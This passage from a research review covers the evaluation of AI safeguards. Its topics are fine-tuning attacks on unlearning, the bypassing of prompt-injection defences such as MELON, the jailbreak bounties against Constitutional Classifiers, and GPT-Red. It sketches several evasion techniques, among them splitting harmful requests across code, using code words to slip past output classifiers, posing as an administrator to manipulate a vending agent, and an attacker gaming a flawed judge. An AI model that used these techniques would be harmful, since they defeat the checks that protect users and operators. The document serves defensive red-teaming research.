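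One of the fine-tuning attacks took a single training step on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology, and it still raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A model could hardly learn that much hazardous biology from one step on harmless text, so the attack must have mostly recovered knowledge the model already had rather than taught it something new.

The bound fails in the first row, where the best prompt attack on the original model reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack reached 0.71. No knowledge had been removed from this model, so tampering had none to restore, while a good prompt could still help elicit the knowledge it contained.

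### A private attack

Five published prompt attacks poorly represent the full range of what an attacker might try. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, therefore supplied a prompt attack that only its staff on the project could see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than for the published attacks, but pruning and benign fine-tuning still predicted the success of the institute's attack.

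A single new attack raised the number of exceptions from one to five, and further attacks could add more. The main experiment also limited the prompt attacks by requiring one string that works on every question. PAIR normally rewrites each request separately, but here it could only write a shared suffix. Che and colleagues left out many-example prompts and translation because these failed consistently in their setting. An attacker who tailors a prompt to one question might do better than any of the attacks they kept.

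The institute also had its own test of dangerous biology, with different questions. Models that did well on WMDP-Bio tended to do well on it too, with a correlation of 0.64. After correcting for that overlap, the results of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio did little to predict results on the institute's test. Pruning and benign fine-tuning were again the exceptions. Tampering may therefore predict the results of a new attack on a familiar task better than it predicts performance on a new task.

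### What tampering adds to a set of prompt attacks

Most evaluators already run some prompt attacks, so they need to know whether adding tampering attacks improves their predictions. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict the strongest prompt attack's success from the success of a few other attacks. They held out each unlearning method in turn, to imitate receiving a model trained in an unknown way, and also held out one prompt attack at a time. With three attacks as predictors, the best set of prompt attacks alone had an R² of 0.77, accounting for about 77% of the variation. Allowing the set to include tampering attacks raised the R² to 0.82.

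Part of the gain may come from having more sets to choose from. Five prompt attacks can form 10 sets of three. Adding six tampering attacks makes 165 possible sets, including the original 10, so the best score can't fall and may rise by chance. Che and colleagues also report that the five sets with the smallest errors all contained a tampering attack. That comparison used twelve attacks, and 200 of the 220 possible sets contain a tampering attack, so five sets drawn at random would all contain one about 62% of the time.

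Che and colleagues argue that the test understates the value of tampering attacks. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are so alike that holding out one leaves a very similar attack among the predictors. A new kind of attack might have no close match. Tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack, because other prompt attacks already predicted it well. They seem to help most with the worst case, but the evidence for a gain of 0.05 is weak.

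### Sixty-five models from one ancestor

All 65 models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 64 of them are checkpoints from eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the data points aren't independent and don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

If the 65 models were independent, 64 successes would make a failure rate above about 7% unlikely. But if the checkpoints of each run succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to eight successes in eight attempts, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

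Comparing checkpoints from different points in training can also produce a correlation. Early on, a model has forgotten little, so there is little for any attack to recover, and later there is more for every attack. Weighting by the unlearning score reduces this effect because early checkpoints score low. The effect also probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. If it did, biology fine-tuning, which restores most of what a model has forgotten, would correlate with prompt attacks too, and it doesn't.

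Che and colleagues repeated the comparison for jailbreaks, using nine published variants of the same Llama model. One variant had been trained to comply with everything, and the rest were meant to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on every variant except the compliant one. That variant had no safeguard to remove, like the original model in the biology experiment. But they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of prompt attacks, and they note that nine models are too few for strong conclusions.

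They did find a correlation with Cascade, a private attack from the testing company Haize Labs that spreads a jailbreak over several turns of conversation. The same caution about nine models applies. Cascade was also strong enough that the single-turn tampering attacks didn't generally outperform it. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate for long conversations would therefore need to let the tampered model converse for as long as the attacker can.

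### Other model families

Beyer and colleagues' ranking of open models is the closest thing to a test across model families. In it, sending the harmful request unchanged predicted the models' order better than embedding attacks did. This is a warning for the experiments on Llama, because a tampering test that predicts prompt attacks may still add nothing to sending the unchanged request, which takes almost no effort.

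In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They tuned each attack separately for each model and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They rejected any attack that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Without this limit, tampering can produce a model that complies but is much less capable. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when they maximized compliance alone.

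Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all fell between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning is evidently a severe test in other model families too, but it gives nearly every model the same result, so it can't rank them. The benchmark contains only tampering attacks, so it doesn't show whether the small remaining differences would predict anything about prompt attacks.

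Training specifically against tampering changed little. The Llama-3-8B variants included models trained with latent perturbations, ReFAT, representation rerouting or TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Che and colleagues had found the same trade-off with the biology version of TAR.

A weaker fine-tuning attack separated the defences better. Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, and tuned two defences against it. One of them, Booster, cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full attack, every configuration scored at least 0.82. A graded series of attacks might therefore rank models that look identical at full strength, much as pruning did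 in the biology experiment. To learn whether that ranking predicts vulnerability to prompt attacks, someone would have to run prompt attacks on the same models.

Casper argues that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could support a safety case for a model whose weights stay private. If fine-tuning can't bring out a harmful capability, prompts probably can't either. This argument applies only to a model that resists such fine-tuning, and the tested models that came closest had lost much of their usefulness.

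### Fine-tuning before an open release

An attacker can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so for these models fine-tuning belongs to the real input space, as embedding attacks do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that a developer can't take back released weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing a model's weights.

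OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars of computing time who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. Then they trained it on biology with a web browser, and on computer security challenges with a terminal.

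A biology test on the stages of creating a biological threat shows why they didn't rely on the released model, which scored zero because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. On debugging laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model scored below the experts even with extra training data.

Training on security tasks barely improved the model's performance. The original model never refused these tasks, so training could not help by removing refusals, and most of its failures came from poor planning and tool use. Overall, the fine-tuned models performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. These results contributed to the company's decision to release gpt-oss.

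Wallace and colleagues also used tampering to bound what prompts can achieve. They tested a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to estimate what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. They call this an upper-bound proxy. But prompts can also improve the score of a model that isn't refusing. A prompt raised the original Llama's biology score from 0.70 to 0.75 even though there was no safeguard to bypass, so a fully compliant o3 might also score higher with the best prompt than with the prompts in the standard test.

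The worst case found for gpt-oss is a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because the search may have missed a stronger attack. Wallace and colleagues note that it could fall short because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. They also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other companies' open models without fine-tuning those models, which probably understated how capable an attacker could make them.

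## Simulated attackers as stand-ins for human ones

A fine-tuned model or a steered hidden state may reveal a weakness that no prompt can exploit. Evaluators can avoid this problem by having software write the prompts. Anyone could send those prompts, so every successful attack is realizable, provided that the software changes only what a real attacker could change and the evaluator judges the replies correctly. The danger is that a person may think of a prompt that the software never writes.

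A miss can come from too few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When p is 0.5%, ten attempts find a failure about 5% of the time and 800 attempts about 98% of the time. But more attempts don't help if the software never writes the kind of prompt that works, since p is then zero.

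### Templates, searches, trained attackers and people

The simplest simulated attacker fills in fixed templates, such as a line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, followed by a harmful command. This takes little computation and gives every model the same test, but a developer can train a model on the templates. Attackers that search, such as PAIR, read the target's replies and revise their prompts. Reinforcement learning can also update the weights of an attacking language model by rewarding it whenever it writes a successful attack. Companies also pay people to attack their models, which is slow and expensive, but people can invent attacks that nobody has programmed.

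Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call an attacker adaptive if it changes its strategy to counter the design of a particular defence and spends considerable resources doing so. Running a published search with its default settings doesn't meet this standard, even though the search responds to the target.

One of their tests was on MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the material. If the model takes the same actions again, MELON flags the material as containing hidden instructions. A search without any information about this design succeeded in 76% of cases. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a description of MELON, it found injections that included an instruction to ignore them if the model was only summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

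### Time to failure

Automated red teaming, in which one language model writes attacks on another, goes back to Perez and colleagues' *Red teaming language models with language models* (2022). Such attackers could produce many examples, but OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that they often repeated known strategies or found new ones that didn't work.

In another 2022 project, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used human attackers and gave them better tools. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. Contractors first wrote examples by hand that the classifier got wrong, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them. Later the contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers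 retrained the classifier after each round.

The measure of robustness was how long a contractor needed to find a new failure. After all the rounds of training, the average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after training, so that test couldn't have detected the improvement. However, the contractors used the same methods in testing as in training, and 26 minutes is not much work for a determined attacker.

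### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Time to failure is an adaptive measure, because each contractor works against the current classifier. Many later defences for chatbots were tested only against fixed attacks or generic searches that used little compute. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of these defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They chose the kind of attacker they thought most likely to work against each defence, and checked the successful attacks by hand. Most of the defences failed in more than 90% of cases.

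Two of the defences only change the prompt, by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against PIGuard, which screens inputs for injections, the success rate was somewhat lower, at 71%. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computation, so these figures show that the defences can be broken but not how much effort a real attacker would need.

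They also tested Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model on fixed injection templates, and the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Chen and colleagues used this fixed-text training as the baseline in their embedding trial and set out to improve it in *SecPO*. After the trial failed, they used PAIR to write the training examples.

For every training example, PAIR generated eight injections, a second language model scored how far each one succeeded, and PAIR revised the best. It did this 30 times, making 240 attempts against the current version of the model. Training took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors.

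Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign's DPO loss compares the trained model with the original on the same injected input. Because the original obeys injections, this holds the trained model back. The new loss, SecPO, shows the original model the input without the injection, as CAPO does with embedding perturbations:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(x')-m_0(x)\,]\big)$$

Here x is the input without the injection and x′ is the same input with it. The margin m is the log-probability of the reply that does the user's task minus that of the reply that follows the injection, written m_θ for the model in training and m₀ for the original model. DPO uses m₀(x′) in place of m₀(x). σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the original model counts. For any single example, SecPO and DPO push the model in the same direction, but SecPO pushes harder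 when the injection strongly sways the original model.

The table shows the success rates of three attackers that Chen and colleagues didn't use in training. Genetic and TAP are searches with up to 800 attempts per case. PISmith is a small language model, trained by reinforcement learning, that gets ten attempts per case.

| Model | Attacker | Fixed templates, DPO | PAIR attacks, DPO | PAIR attacks, SecPO |
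|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

On Llama, stronger training attacks lowered the success rates by 53 to 72 percentage points, and the new loss lowered them by about 17 to 20 more. On Qwen, the new loss lowered the Genetic search's success rate more than the stronger training attacks did. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on injections saved from the Llama run, which PAIR had tailored to Llama. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the new loss on fixed templates, so it doesn't show how well the loss works without stronger training attacks.

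Another experiment isolates the effect of the attacks. Chen and colleagues changed only the injections in the training data for SecOPD, a separate training method, replacing simple ones with those saved from Llama. On Qwen, the success rate of the Genetic search fell from 86.7% to 34.4%.

The gains came with little loss of usefulness. Llama's average score on six ordinary benchmarks was 46.9% before any training and 47.5% after SecPO. The protection also extended to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, although the training data contained no agent tasks. In 80 cases from AgentDojo, an agent benchmark, the Genetic search succeeded on 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That increase understates the extra effort because it leaves out the cases in which all 800 attempts failed.

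However, all three unseen attackers were language models, and two of them search much as PAIR does. The experiment therefore shows that robustness carries over from one simulated attacker to others, but not that it carries over to people. The attacks that still worked also give some reason for concern, because they often presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, as a human con artist might. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on another agent benchmark, the model completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

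### People and software on the same defences

Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. On a selected set of cases, at least one person succeeded on every case, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. This compares one program with the combined efforts of a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would have done better than the search.

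Li and colleagues, whose human attackers did far better than six automated attacks combined, used fewer people per case, with up to three working separately on each request. Human reviewers and a language model checked their successes. The ranking of two defences also reversed when the attackers were human. CYGNET's developers had reported that no automated attack got past it, whereas a few got past RR, the defence that disrupts harmful hidden states. Human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against CYGNET and 51.7% against RR. The automated results for CYGNET come from a different study, so the reversal is less certain.

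People were also better at recovering forgotten knowledge. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people spent a total of 240 hours attacking a model trained with the unlearning method RMU. Their success rate on 43 biology questions was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. They could use a different attack for each question, whereas the attacks in Che and colleagues' experiments could not vary by question.

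Humans may have done better partly because the automated attacks were weak. Li and colleagues ran those attacks with default settings, and all six together succeeded on 8.3% of requests against RR. A year later, Nasr and colleagues attacked the same defence, also called Circuit Breakers, with a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which succeeded on every request they tried. The two studies may differ in the exact model and the judge, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 90 points. In 2024, a developer who relied on the automated result would have concluded that RR was nearly secure, when it was vulnerable to both people and stronger automated attacks.

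### Synthetic training, human testing

Anthropic used simulated attacks to build a defence, then tested it against paid human attackers for thousands of hours. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model wrote most of the training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Other programs disguised these examples by translating or paraphrasing them, and a model without safety training wrote new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks.

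The company then invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would make the chatbot answer all ten test questions. It offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid out $95,000 in total. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained a strategy that made the chatbot answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. No report got it to answer more than five in as much detail as the unprotected model.

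That version was too strict to be practical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. In the original study, human attackers tested only the stricter version, so the evidence for the practical one came from the automated test.

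*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests four more practical systems with human attackers. It counts a jailbreak as a serious vulnerability if the jailbreak gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries by attackers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
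| separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| one classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| hidden-state probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

People found four jailbreaks that got the oldest system to answer every question, after an average of 27 hours each. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through computer code and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model use innocent code words in its reply, so that the output classifier couldn't recognize the subject. Cunningham and colleagues responded by having a single classifier read the request and the reply together.

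The rates suggest steady progress, but they are based on very few successes. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable per query, the newest would still have at most one of their combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. The questions and the payments also changed between tests. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, using substantial effort and automated tools. A test that compares human attackers with automated ones doesn't cover people who use automated tools.

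Software has since broken such classifiers too. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers that took 660,000 queries and cost $330, and says that nobody had publicly reported an automated success before. People sent a similar number of queries to the oldest system in the table, although the automated attack may have faced a different version. The $330 is far less than Anthropic paid its attackers, but it presumably excludes the researchers' time. A company might also notice an account that sends hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries.

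### GPT-Red and the human competition

The largest simulated attacker described so far is GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as it uses for the same stage of training in its recent products. In each round, GPT-Red may edit one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a web page, and can test drafts on the target before submitting an attack. It earns a reward if the attack is valid and works. The targets train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

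OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary of the project, compares GPT-Red with people on scenarios from an earlier public prompt injection competition. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Even GPT-5.5, writing one attack without trying it on the target, did about as well as people.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The organizers later built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for any combination of model and scenario. People must therefore have succeeded in at least 298 of the 533 combinations, or 56%.

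GPT-5.1 may have been much harder to attack than the other models, which would explain the 13%. But OpenAI doesn't say how it calculated the figure. If it is the average success rate of individual human attacks, it doesn't measure how many scenarios people could solve between them. The human participants and GPT-Red also didn't have matched budgets. Participants could choose their models and scenarios, and had to hide the attack from the user in nearly every scenario. GPT-Red worked systematically through each scenario in OpenAI's copy of the competition.

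The result is still good evidence that software can now outperform typical human attempts when the scenario, the goal and the place for the attack are fixed. Wallace and colleagues note that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people overall, because they may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise describes manual testing as critical for finding new kinds of attack. But an early version of GPT-Red also found a new kind, in which it wrote text resembling the target's private reasoning and the target treated that text as its own conclusions. Another group independently found the same attack at about the same time.

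GPT-Red also broke a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attack on a simulation, much as others design stickers in simulated street scenes, before using it on the real agent. By posing as a trusted administrator, it changed the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also achieved its other two goals by getting the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

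### Variety and the judge of success

A simulated attacker with a large budget can still try only a few kinds of attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single target, it often settled on one narrow type of attack. Training it against many targets, each robust in different ways, made it search for each target's weaknesses. In one run with nine targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. A developer who trains a model against such an attacker gets more varied examples.

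OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate its reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios. GPT-5.6 also withstood all the recorded human attacks from the competition, but people had written those attacks against older models and might do better if they could try new ones on GPT-5.6.

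A simulated attacker also needs a reliable judge. If the judge makes mistakes, the attacker can raise false alarms even with real prompts, and an attacker rewarded by the judge will tend to find those mistakes. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target had to avoid emojis and symbols, and a program checked its replies. An attacker learned to ask for an answer in Chinese, because the program counted Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues therefore give no reward for attacks that fail their validity checks. For jailbreaks, they reject prompts that already contain the forbidden information and only ask the model to translate it.

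Human attackers also exploit judges. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best reports in their programme hadn't really defeated the classifiers. Some attackers had rephrased a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others had elicited very long answers that earned points from the automated grader just for their length. The true success rate was therefore probably lower than reported.

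Chen and colleagues measured this kind of error. Their benchmark counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the reply, so a reply containing "indicate" could count as a success for an attack that asked for "cat". They checked 1,024 replies by hand and found 67 false successes. They also had three language models judge each reply three times, and counted a success only if all nine verdicts agreed. This method matched the human labels in every case.
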